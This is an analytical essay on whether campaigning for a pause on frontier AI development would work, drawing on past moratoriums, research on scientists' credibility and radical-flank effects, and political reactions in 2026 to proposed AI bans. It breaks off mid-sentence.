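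Barnett cites German nuclear power as an example of a short pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut the oldest reactors for three months, then decided to close all the country's reactors. The last three stopped in April 2023. But an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had postponed it only months before the accident. The pause gave opponents of nuclear power a chance to reverse that postponement. This supports Barnett's point that a temporary halt can serve people who already had broader aims, though the example is less relevant to countries where such a movement is weak.

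### A restriction that tightened

Unlike a moratorium, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 began by limiting named chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, without banning any of them. Rich countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries had ten more years and, from 1990, help from a common fund. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and all of them eventually did.

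The treaty requires members to review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratification. Members used these powers quickly. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

Compliance with the ban on CFCs has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Anyone with the right instruments can measure these gases in the air, much as they can detect an atmospheric nuclear test.

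Chemical companies could also make money from replacements for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits before the Montreal Protocol was signed, and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Governments have found greenhouse gases far harder to limit, partly because the substitutes cost more for decades. Still, the protocol shows that a modest rule can grow into a near-total ban if it includes a way to tighten the limits. Campaigners who want to halt AI development therefore don't necessarily give up that goal by starting with targeted regulation.

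### End conditions, scope and substitutes

The next table compares the cases on three possible explanations for how they turned out.

| Case | Stated end condition | Scope | Substitute for what stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Conference and containment methods | Two kinds of experiment | Few | Resumed under rules after seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Framework for funding decisions | Three sorts of virus | Safer research on the same viruses | Resumed after 38 months |
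| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | A new policy | Any pathogen | Safer research | Funding ban for seven kinds of experiment |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, then a hoped-for treaty | All tests | Few | Collapse after 34 months |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | None | Three environments | Underground tests | Still in force |
| Human cloning | Usually none | One practice | Other fertility treatments | Lasting bans |
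| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Oldest reactors | Other sources of electricity | Full phase-out |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | None; scheduled cuts | Named chemicals | Replacement chemicals | Tighter limits, then phase-out |

Having a stated end condition only partly explains why some moratoriums ended as planned. The two halts in biology that ended on their stated terms had one, but so did the German moratorium and the 2025 suspension, which became stricter. The people in charge in 1975 and 2017 wanted the work to resume, while those in charge in 2011 and 2026 mostly did not.

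Narrow restrictions seem more likely to survive, because fewer people have a reason to fight them. They don't always last, though. The ban on cloning and the pause on virus research were both narrow, but governments kept the first and dropped the second.

The explanation that best fits the record is that restrictions lasted where people could get most of what they wanted in some other way. The broad moratorium on weapons tests left weapons designers with few alternatives, and it collapsed. For AI, the obvious substitute for a stronger model is fuller use of existing ones. A pause on development that leaves current models in service might therefore last longer than the civil society moratorium of September 2026, which would also withdraw those models.

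### How much can these cases tell us about AI?

There are many ways to make three explanations fit eight cases, and the cases are not independent, since two concern the same virus research and two concern the same weapons. Barnett's own list names three moratoriums that ended quickly and three that lasted, which is too few to give a base rate. Even if those six were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of moratoriums that last would run from about 12 to 88 percent. The six are also famous cases, and people may have forgotten many other pauses that ended quickly.

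Most past moratoriums threatened much smaller commercial interests than a general pause on frontier AI would. Nobody was selling gain-of-function viruses or cloned children, and CFCs were a minor part of DuPont's business. The companies that an AI pause would hurt are among the largest in the world, and governments would worry about losing a military advantage, as they did in 1961. On this evidence, a pause is more likely to fail by collapsing early than by becoming the permanent halt that Barnett feared.

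Germany's nuclear phase-out is the main evidence that firm public opposition can overcome large commercial interests. The phase-out went ahead even though utilities had invested heavily in nuclear power and the government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

AI researchers also lack a measure of risk like the one that made the recombinant DNA moratorium easy to end. Biologists could count how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and they could use each safe experiment to help judge the next. Until AI researchers have a comparable measure, politicians would probably decide when to resume development, as they did with gain-of-function research in 2026.

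## Did climate scientists do better by stating risks than by demanding remedies?

If politicians will decide when AI development stops and restarts, it matters what AI experts tell them. Experts can describe the danger and leave the response to others, or they can also demand a halt. Hubinger wants them to warn loudly about the danger but opposes pressing them to demand a halt, citing climate change as a comparison. Climate scientists have been warning the public for almost forty years, so there is some evidence for testing his advice.

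### What Hubinger claimed

Hubinger made the comparison in two comments in 2023. In the later one, under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he replied to a reader who wanted Christiano's view of a well-enforced global pause "shouted from the rooftops". Hubinger said people should shout that the risk of extinction is real, but not that a sufficiently good pause would solve it. He thought many causes had suffered from a kind of "purity-testing", in which scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy because it would work if someone could enact it with a magic button. He saw no use in making climate scientists call for the end of capitalism, because he thought there were much more effective remedies than a communist revolution.

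Hubinger linked to an earlier, briefer version of the comparison, which he had made in a comment on *Lying is cowardice not strategy*. That 2023 post, by Connor Leahy and a co-author, accused AI safety researchers of hiding their belief that AI development should stop. Hubinger agreed that people should say clearly that they think AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that they should all call for a pause, mainly because he did not think a "generic pause" would be good policy. He thought that getting scientists to say publicly that climate change was a real risk had helped, but that pressing them to say "environmentalism/degrowth/etc." would solve it had "substantially hurt the cause", even though a magic button that halved consumption probably would solve it. Degrowth means deliberately shrinking production and consumption, usually in rich countries.

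In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that he would "absolutely" press a button that stopped all progress towards human-level AI for fifty years, but he objected to making every expert say such things in public.

The comparison involves three claims about climate change, which need different kinds of evidence:

- scientists' statements about the risk helped climate policy;
- demands for particular remedies damaged scientists' credibility;
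- those demands also damaged climate policy.

Loss of credibility is the most obvious way a scientist's demand could harm a cause and the easiest of the three to test in an experiment, though Hubinger did not mention it.

### Does a pause resemble the end of capitalism?

One reader replied that ending capitalism would not clearly solve climate change, because the effect depends on what replaces it. The Soviet Union, which was not capitalist, burned enormous amounts of coal and oil.

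Halving consumption is a better example, but it would not solve the problem either. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People now emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so over ten years the world warms by about

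10 × 40 × 0.45/1,000 = 0.18°C.

If halving consumption halved emissions, the figure would fall to 0.09°C, so the magic button would slow warming but not stop it. The button is therefore more like an AI pause than Hubinger perhaps intended, because a pause also buys time without making anything safe by itself.

The same reader pointed out that a revolution would transform society, while a pause would keep AI companies from transforming it. Degrowth is also an imperfect comparison, because it would take away things people already have, while a pause would mostly delay or prevent new ones, and people usually resent a loss more than a missed gain. This objection is weaker for investors, chipmakers and construction workers, who would lose money as soon as a pause began.

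The reader's best objection was that even a successful revolution would not be the most effective climate policy, while a successful pause might be the most effective AI policy. As a reply to *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries* noted, two arguments can have similar forms but different conclusions. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars let people cut emissions without consuming less, so a climate scientist who demands degrowth ignores remedies that are more popular and already partly work. AI researchers have nothing comparable, because nobody knows how to align superintelligence. Hubinger thought responsible scaling policies could fill this role, but one of his main disagreements with the pause campaigners is whether such rules are good enough. His comparison persuades only people who already think a better remedy than a pause is available.

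These objections are about whether a pause is a good remedy, so Hubinger's tactical point could still hold. It requires only that listeners find the demand extreme and think less of the experts who make it. But a pause is closer to ordinary politics than degrowth is. According to Pocket's *Can we save the planet by shrinking the economy*, no politician had endorsed degrowth when the article appeared. Members of both houses of Congress have sponsored a moratorium on AI data centres.

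### Do demands cost scientists their credibility?

Many climate scientists fear that demanding remedies will damage their credibility. The 47 interviewed for *Advocacy* worried that the public would stop trusting them and that colleagues would doubt their ability to do objective work. Many scientists engage in activism anyway. *Actions speak louder than words*, a 2024 argument for activism by scientists, cites a survey in which a quarter of IPCC authors had attended demonstrations, and a larger one in which 10 percent of scientists had taken part in civil disobedience.

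John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested the fear in the summer of 2014. As a member of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. There were six versions of the post:

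- a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million;
- the risks and impacts of climate change;
- the pros and cons of different proposals;
- a general call for action;
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants;
- a call to build more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility, and according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, it did so only slightly. Readers' opinion of scientists in general hardly changed. The publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), concluded that Americans are more likely to object when a scientist endorses something specific. It seems more likely that people objected to nuclear power itself, because the call to limit emissions from coal plants was also specific and did not lower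 Wilson's credibility. Kotcher's team, quoted in IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*, suggested that some readers wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change. Those readers would think a scientist who recommends it is incompetent.

Because a Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) used newspaper opinion pieces instead. In autumn 2015 the researchers showed 2,453 American adults an article by the same Dr Wilson, supposedly from *USA Today*, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another also called for a law to warn the public, such as one requiring restaurant signs about hand-washing and flu. A third called instead for a law to regulate or compel, such as one requiring annual flu shots. Participants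 rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale.

The table shows the change in credibility compared with the version that only described the danger, and how controversial readers rated the tougher remedy on a five-point scale.

| Topic | Controversy of the tougher remedy | Change with the mild remedy | Change with the tougher remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 3.64 | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | 3.25 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
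| Severe weather | 3.20 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | 3.51 | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Four of these eight changes are statistically significant: the loss over compulsory flu shots, both gains on severe weather, and the gain from the mild climate remedy. On climate change, Wilson did worse when he only described the danger than when he also proposed a modest remedy, and no better than when he proposed a controversial one. This counts against advising scientists to state the risk and keep quiet about remedies. It fits Hubinger's own approach of warning about the risk and recommending a fairly moderate policy.

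Readers found the tougher climate remedy almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, but only the call for flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility, so controversy alone does not explain the results. People may object more strongly to a law about their own bodies than to one about energy, though the experiment did not test this.

Both experiments had only about 200 readers for each version, so they could easily have missed small effects. The margin of error for the tougher climate remedy is about a quarter of a point in either direction. Neither experiment tested a demand close to degrowth or the end of capitalism. Readers rated even the mild climate remedy 2.84 for controversy, not far below the 3.51 for the tougher one. A demand that most people consider outlandish might do much more damage.

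Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. They expected this to reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not. Scientists' activism may change fewer minds than its supporters or critics assume.

Scientists do seem to lose trust when they take sides in an election. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment that reminded some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The reminder lowered trust in the journal, particularly among Donald Trump's supporters, and raised it little or not at all among Biden's. It also lowered trust in scientists as a whole. But it had only a small effect, which could have been chance, on whether participants believed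 a statement that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. AI experts who demand a halt could lose trust in a similar way if people come to see the halt as one party's policy. Two prominent figures of the left already sponsor the best-known American bill.

The public generally doesn't mind scientists taking positions. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23 percent of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter had no opinion on scientists' involvement in policymaking. But support was strongest among people who already trusted scientists, who are not the people scientists most need to persuade.

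Demanding a remedy can therefore reduce a scientist's credibility, but in these experiments it usually didn't. The exceptions involved remedies that many people disliked for their own reasons.

### When people dislike the cure

Scientists whom the public respects can still fail to convince people, and one reason may be *solution aversion*, the tendency to deny a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, described it in 2014. They showed Republicans and Democrats a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, together with a remedy. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats'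 answers did not depend on the remedy.

People on the left responded similarly on crime. When Campbell and Kay presented looser gun laws as an answer to violent break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to downplay how common break-ins are.

This is the best experimental support for Hubinger's view, because it shows how a demand could hurt a cause even if nobody thought less of the scientist. But each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, and once the researchers divided them by party and remedy, each percentage probably described a few dozen people at most. Differences as large as 33 points often shrink when researchers repeat a small experiment with more people.

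The finding also supports Hubinger's advice less than it first seems to. Most economists recommend a carbon tax, and nobody would call it a purity test, but Republicans still disliked it because of their politics. Similarly, someone who distrusts government might react as badly to licences for AI models as to a pause. Scientists also have little control over which remedies people hear about. If newspapers and politicians are already discussing a carbon tax, or a moratorium on AI, solution aversion can set in even when scientists don't mention it.

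### What happened to climate policy

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a U.S. Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the world was getting warmer. An Asterisk essay critical of the climate movement treats this testimony as the beginning of climate science as the public knows it. Few people had paid attention when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius modelled the greenhouse effect in 1896, or when scientists advised President Johnson about carbon dioxide in the 1960s.

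Governments moved quickly after Hansen spoke. They set up the IPCC later in 1988 and agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, two years after its first assessment. Its second assessment, in 1995, preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2012. The fifth, completed in 2014, preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015. In its assessments, the IPCC describes risks and compares possible responses, but it does not tell governments which to choose. Governments could hardly have negotiated these treaties without an agreed account of the danger, so it is reasonable to believe that stating the risk helped put climate change on the agenda.

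Climate scientists also called for remedies, so it is harder to show that this worked because they stuck to describing risks. Within a week of Hansen's testimony, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Hansen himself became an open campaigner, and in 2008 he persuaded the activist Bill McKibben to demand that the world bring atmospheric carbon dioxide down to 350 parts per million. Scientists never spent a long period only describing the risk, so nobody can compare the two approaches by looking at what happened before and after they began calling for remedies.

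Getting onto the agenda was also not enough to cut emissions. According to Asterisk, fossil fuels supplied about 90 percent of the world's energy in 1990 and still supply 87 percent. A 2024 experiment suggests one reason. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries how strongly climate scientists agree. This made them slightly more likely to believe in climate change and to worry about it, but no more likely to support public action.

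Specific climate remedies have a poor record in the United States, and not simply because their demands were extreme. Carbon pricing makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit. President Clinton's proposed energy tax, a similar policy, failed in the Senate in 1993. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate never voted on it. Voters in Washington State, one of the more environmentally minded states, rejected carbon pricing in 2016 and again in 2018. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, though the European Union has kept one since 2005.

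Cost is enough to explain most of these failures, whether or not scientists were overzealous. Asterisk notes that most people tell pollsters they accept climate science and support climate policy in general, but are not willing to pay much for it.

Congress then tried a more appealing remedy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to people and companies that bought or built clean technology, mostly solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars. It passed without any Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans, without any Democratic votes, ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. A moderate policy that offered something to nearly everyone did not survive a change of government intact, which is a reason to doubt that moderate AI rules would last longer than a pause.

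The party divide on climate change is therefore central to what went wrong, and its timing is a problem for Hubinger's claim about degrowth. Gallup found in 1997 that about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so. The most prominent calls from scientists for an end to growth came much later. In 2019, more than 11,000 scientists signed a letter urging governments to stop making economic growth their goal. *Scientists outline key policies for degrowth in the fight against climate change* (2022) reports that eight specialists in ecological economics set out degrowth policies in *Nature* that year. These statements came too late to have caused the divide, though they might have deepened it. The scientists also seem to have made them by choice, and Hubinger gave no example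 of anyone pressing a reluctant scientist to do so.

Demands for emission cuts could still have contributed to the divide, since it opened in the years after Kyoto. But fossil-fuel companies were also paying for campaigns to cast doubt on the science then, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, became the best-known advocate of action. There is no good way to separate these influences.

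According to a 2013 opinion piece on Common Dreams, climate scientists' restraint about policy never mattered, because conservatives see science as one of the institutions of the left and would have rejected climate science regardless. But the claim that rejection was inevitable is hard to reconcile with the Gallup figures for 1997, when the two parties agreed.

The claim that demands for remedies hurt climate policy thus remains a conjecture. Climate policy did suffer, at least in the United States, but scientists' demands are one of several possible causes.

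### Open values and false certainty

Some climate scientists think their colleagues should advocate more openly. In 2024 the geographer Ulf Büntgen wrote that he was worried about climate scientists becoming activists. Christel van Eck, Lydia Messling and Katharine Hayhoe replied that nobody can do science without values, and that scientists should be frank about theirs. A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, agreed with them and argued that hiding one's values is a fragile strategy, because every scientist has some and opponents will use them to discredit the work. A scientist who says "these are the facts, this is what I care about, and so this is what I recommend" has no hidden values for opponents to expose.

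Tim Palmer, who wrote *The Primacy of Doubt*, a book about uncertainty in science, disagreed in the comments. He considered it an objective statement, which any scientific society could make, that to reduce the risk of extreme weather, people must cut emissions. But saying simply that people must cut emissions depends on value judgements, in which climate scientists are no more expert than anyone else. In his experience, undecided people listen better when scientists keep the two statements apart.

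The same distinction helps with the dispute over AI. The reader who objected to Hubinger's comparison pointed out that saying a policy would solve a problem is different from endorsing it. An expert can say that a long, well-enforced global halt would reduce the risk and still recommend something else as more practical. Another participant answered that this is a lot of nuance for the general public. The reader then asked only that the point appear in every detailed policy document, not on bumper stickers. Kotcher's experiment gives this approach some support, since Wilson lost no credibility by discussing the pros and cons of different proposals.

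An essay in Asterisk argues instead that climate advocates did damage by claiming too much certainty and by setting thresholds that have no basis in physics. The danger grows steadily, with no sudden change at 350 parts per million or at 1.5 or 2 degrees of warming. In 2018 *The Guardian* reported that the world had "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe", but the IPCC had given 2030 only as the approximate deadline for staying under 1.5 degrees. The essay also criticises researchers who treated an implausibly high forecast of coal use as business as usual.

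If Asterisk is right, scientists and campaigners lost trust by overstating the climate risk, so stating risks was not as safe as Hubinger's comparison implies. But the essay has no data showing that exaggeration reduced trust, and trust has declined in institutions of all kinds. The essay also concedes that the climate targets worked for a while. President Biden cited the 1.5-degree limit in 2021, and his administration later passed the largest climate subsidies in American history.

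The warning is relevant to AI experts, who often attach dates to their fears. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, for example, covers the next ten years. If nothing terrible has happened by 2036, many people will remember it as a false alarm, even though he thought survival was more likely. Experts can therefore lose credibility even if they only talk about the risk and never demand a remedy.

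### Who is asking

People judge experts partly by their motives. In the experiment by Beall and colleagues, much of the effect of Wilson's proposals on his credibility came from whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public. Trust in the motives of real climate scientists was low in a 2016 Pew survey cited in *There is not one public*, which found that only 23 percent of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate research most of the time.

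Earlier research that Beall's team reviewed also found that people can trust speakers more when the speakers seem to argue against their own interests. This may reverse Hubinger's advice for some of its intended audience. An AI company's employee who calls for a halt is putting a large salary at risk. A colleague who calls for testing rules, under which the company can keep building, may look self-serving even if the rules are the better policy. A suspicious listener could still dismiss both as advertising the power of the company's products. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating Kotcher's experiment with an AI researcher in Dr Wilson's place, employed by a company in one version and by a university in another.

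## Does campaigning for a pause help or hinder milder rules?

Someone who calls for a pause may keep the public's trust and still change how people view others who worry about AI. A senator who thinks a pause is absurd might find a law requiring AI testing reasonable by comparison, or might dismiss all concerns about AI. Social scientists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing the *radical flank effect*. The effect is positive if support for the moderates rises and negative if it falls.

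The United States is unlikely to adopt a pause, so a campaign's effect on milder rules may matter more than the pause itself. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with no new policy, 17 percent with targeted rules and 23 percent with a badly made pause. A campaign that makes the bad pause one percentage point more likely adds 0.03 percentage points of risk. That increase is canceled if the campaign also makes targeted rules one point more likely, and doubled if it makes them one point less likely.

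### Radical tactics and radical aims

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the "radical flank effect" in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights groups. As more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But a history like this can't show whether those donations would have risen without the radicals.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two experiments with American adults. In the second, 1,656 people read about a fictional climate group that, depending on the version, wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Whichever goal it had, the group was described as either holding peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaging oil companies'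 property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate climate group and rated their support for it out of 100.

| First group's tactics | Support for the moderate group if the first group's aim was moderate | Support if its aim was radical |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Destructive | 73.5 | 72.8 |

In the second experiment, the radical group's destructive tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points, while its radical aim made no significant difference. Similarly, in the first experiment, with 1,116 people and animal campaign groups, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the radical group had blocked traffic and thrown blood and entrails on delivery trucks. Both effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group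 lost a good deal of support in both experiments.

Pause campaigners have a radical aim but mostly march, petition and lobby for it, so the closest match in the table is the peaceful group with the radical aim. The moderates gained 1.8 points from that group. With about 400 people in each cell, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real gain of several points. On this evidence, a peaceful pause campaign does little to help or hurt milder proposals.

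Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also made a positive result more likely, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could hardly avoid comparing them. In politics, people may hear about the moderates months after hearing about the other group, and remember only that both belong to the same movement. Opponents can encourage this by treating the two groups as one.

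*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The pollster YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, reported that the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

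But that link was weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Multiplied together, these figures account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. The UN climate conference took place in the same fortnight and may explain much of the rest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. Those who initially had little sympathy with Friends of the Earth may even have become slightly less supportive.

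The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit from extreme protest. Researchers showed each person in a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens one of several protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies. Support for a more moderate group did not increase. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with fewer than 500 people each. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies in which disruptive protest damaged the activists' image but showed no sign of harming the wider cause.

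The evidence that radicals help moderates is a poor basis for a strategy. The benefit is small where it appears at all, and it seems to come from tactics that most pause campaigners don't use. But the evidence that radical aims hurt moderates is no better.

### Two reasons AI might be different

Leicht thinks the radical flank effect won't help AI safety even if it helped other causes. The effect needs moderates who share the radicals' broad goals but want gentler means, and Leicht saw none in the U.S. Congress in March 2026. Moderate Democrats rejected the whole idea of a pause instead of offering a softer version, and the AI proposal that Senator Elissa Slotkin had recently made seemed to Leicht to concern different problems. Leicht also expected moderates to attack the pause because that is an easy way to show that their own bills are not anti-technology.

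That last prediction fits a positive flank effect well. A senator who condemns a moratorium to make a testing law look sensible is using the radicals as the theory describes, and Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more when they openly distance themselves from the radicals. The tactic is bad for the pause, but it harms milder rules only if the senator never proposes any.

Leicht's other reason is that moderates might borrow the wrong things from pause campaigners. Climate campaigners can welcome almost any measure that cuts emissions, since even a small carbon tax does some good, but a partial pause might do harm, for instance by stopping work in only one country. Moderates would also find it easier to adopt the campaigners' worries about jobs than those about extinction. This is a good argument against partial pauses, but it is weaker if moderates respond with the measures Leicht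 recommends, which are safety reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different worry in 2023. He expected public pressure to make companies spend their effort on safety work that looks good to outsiders. The most useful alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so a company that wants to calm the public may prefer something simpler. At the extreme, he feared, compliance and public relations departments could replace safety teams. He accepted that public pressure would get more done than persuading companies and policymakers directly, though he thought direct persuasion was working.

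He expected something similar from governments, citing environmental examples such as bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. He also imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lawmakers might then regulate that training method heavily, and companies might switch to something more dangerous, such as letting AI systems improve themselves. Publicity could also make AI so controversial that legislators could no longer agree on measures they would otherwise have passed quietly.

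Shah knew the usual answer, that loud campaigners create the pressure and quieter experts use it to get a better policy. He thought this works when the right policy is fairly obvious, but that it isn't obvious for alignment. His objection is therefore strongest against pressure on research methods. It is weaker for rules that outsiders can check, such as a duty to report incidents, because companies find it harder to fake compliance with them. Shah worked for one of the companies whose researchers he wanted to protect from public pressure, though that doesn't make him wrong about how they would respond.

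### Should people who want a halt say so?

These arguments treat a call for a pause as a tactic. In *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, Leahy and Gabe argued in 2023 that people who believe AI development should stop have a duty to say so, whatever the effect on their influence. They had met many researchers, investors and politicians who thought a stop would be best but infeasible, and who concluded that they should recommend something feasible and keep quiet about the stop to avoid looking extreme. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably misleads listeners about what the speaker believes.

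Leahy and Gabe also thought it was bad strategy. People had often told them that theirs was a minority view, and they blamed this on safety experts who publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies. The evaluation group that proposed those policies had called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe argued that each expert who stayed silent made the next one look more eccentric for speaking, and that the demand for a moratorium would stop seeming extreme if the experts all spoke at once.

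Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the danger of AI much more mildly to the U.S. Senate than he had in writing, even when asked directly. In May 2023 a senator asked him about his earlier written statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. When another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, he said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

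Other readers objected that recommending a second-best policy isn't a lie. Someone who prefers a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most staff at the AI companies and their funders believed that development should stop. If they didn't, such a norm would lead people to treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

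The minimum-wage example suggests the same compromise as the reply to Hubinger: an expert can say that a well-designed halt would solve the problem and also that another policy is more likely to work. The reader who suggested this wanted everyone with influence over policy to know that many experts considered a halt the ideal solution. Otherwise, officials might reject a halt without realising that the experts advising them had ruled it out only on political grounds.

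How much an expert should say depends on why they don't campaign for a pause. Leahy and Gabe's argument is strong against experts who think a pause would be excellent but will never happen. Politicians judge what is possible partly by what experts ask for, so these experts' silence helps to prevent a pause they would welcome.

An expert who expects legislators to write a harmful pause, as Leicht does, would not want to make one more likely, no matter how many other experts spoke up. They can still say truthfully that a well-designed halt would reduce the risk, but they have good reason to add immediately that they oppose the bill before Congress. Campaigners who reply that the pause has become more popular don't address this objection.

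### What happened in 2026

Moderate Democrats reacted to the Senate's data-centre bill within hours of its announcement on 25 March. In Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026), Senator Mark Warner says that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker". According to Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal*, Senator John Fetterman called it "China First" and in the same post supported "appropriate guardrails". Leicht wrote a week later, so these reactions inspired the argument and can't count as independent evidence for it. Warner represents Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, so he might have opposed a construction ban anyway.

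The bill did attract some interest from the right, where the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with its sponsors' concerns.

By September the demands had grown. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on 3 September that Sanders was considering a ban on superintelligence. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill included penalties of up to 20 years in prison and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

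The superintelligence bill is much closer to a general pause than the data-centre bill is, and closer to the concerns of people who fear catastrophe. It defines superintelligence to include any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Leicht had expected those concerns to fade as the idea spread, but in Sanders's case they became more prominent. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes human survival and the superintelligence ban as the centre of Sanders's political strategy by December. But Sanders belongs to the radical wing, and Leicht's prediction was about what moderates would take from it.

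Some AI company employees endorsed the September bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Leahy and Gabe had asked company staff to speak this openly three years earlier.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 15 September 2026).

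The company leaders' change of course looks most like a positive flank effect. On 12 September, nine days after news of Sanders's proposed ban, Amodei called for slower development. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had backed him by the evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set, and named Sanders's pause as the more extreme alternative. The day before, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Wants Governments to Stop 'Catastrophic' AI Models Before They Are Deployed* (2026) had reported that Anthropic proposed giving governments the legal power to block dangerous releases, along with stricter testing and penalties.

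But the companies had several other reasons to act:

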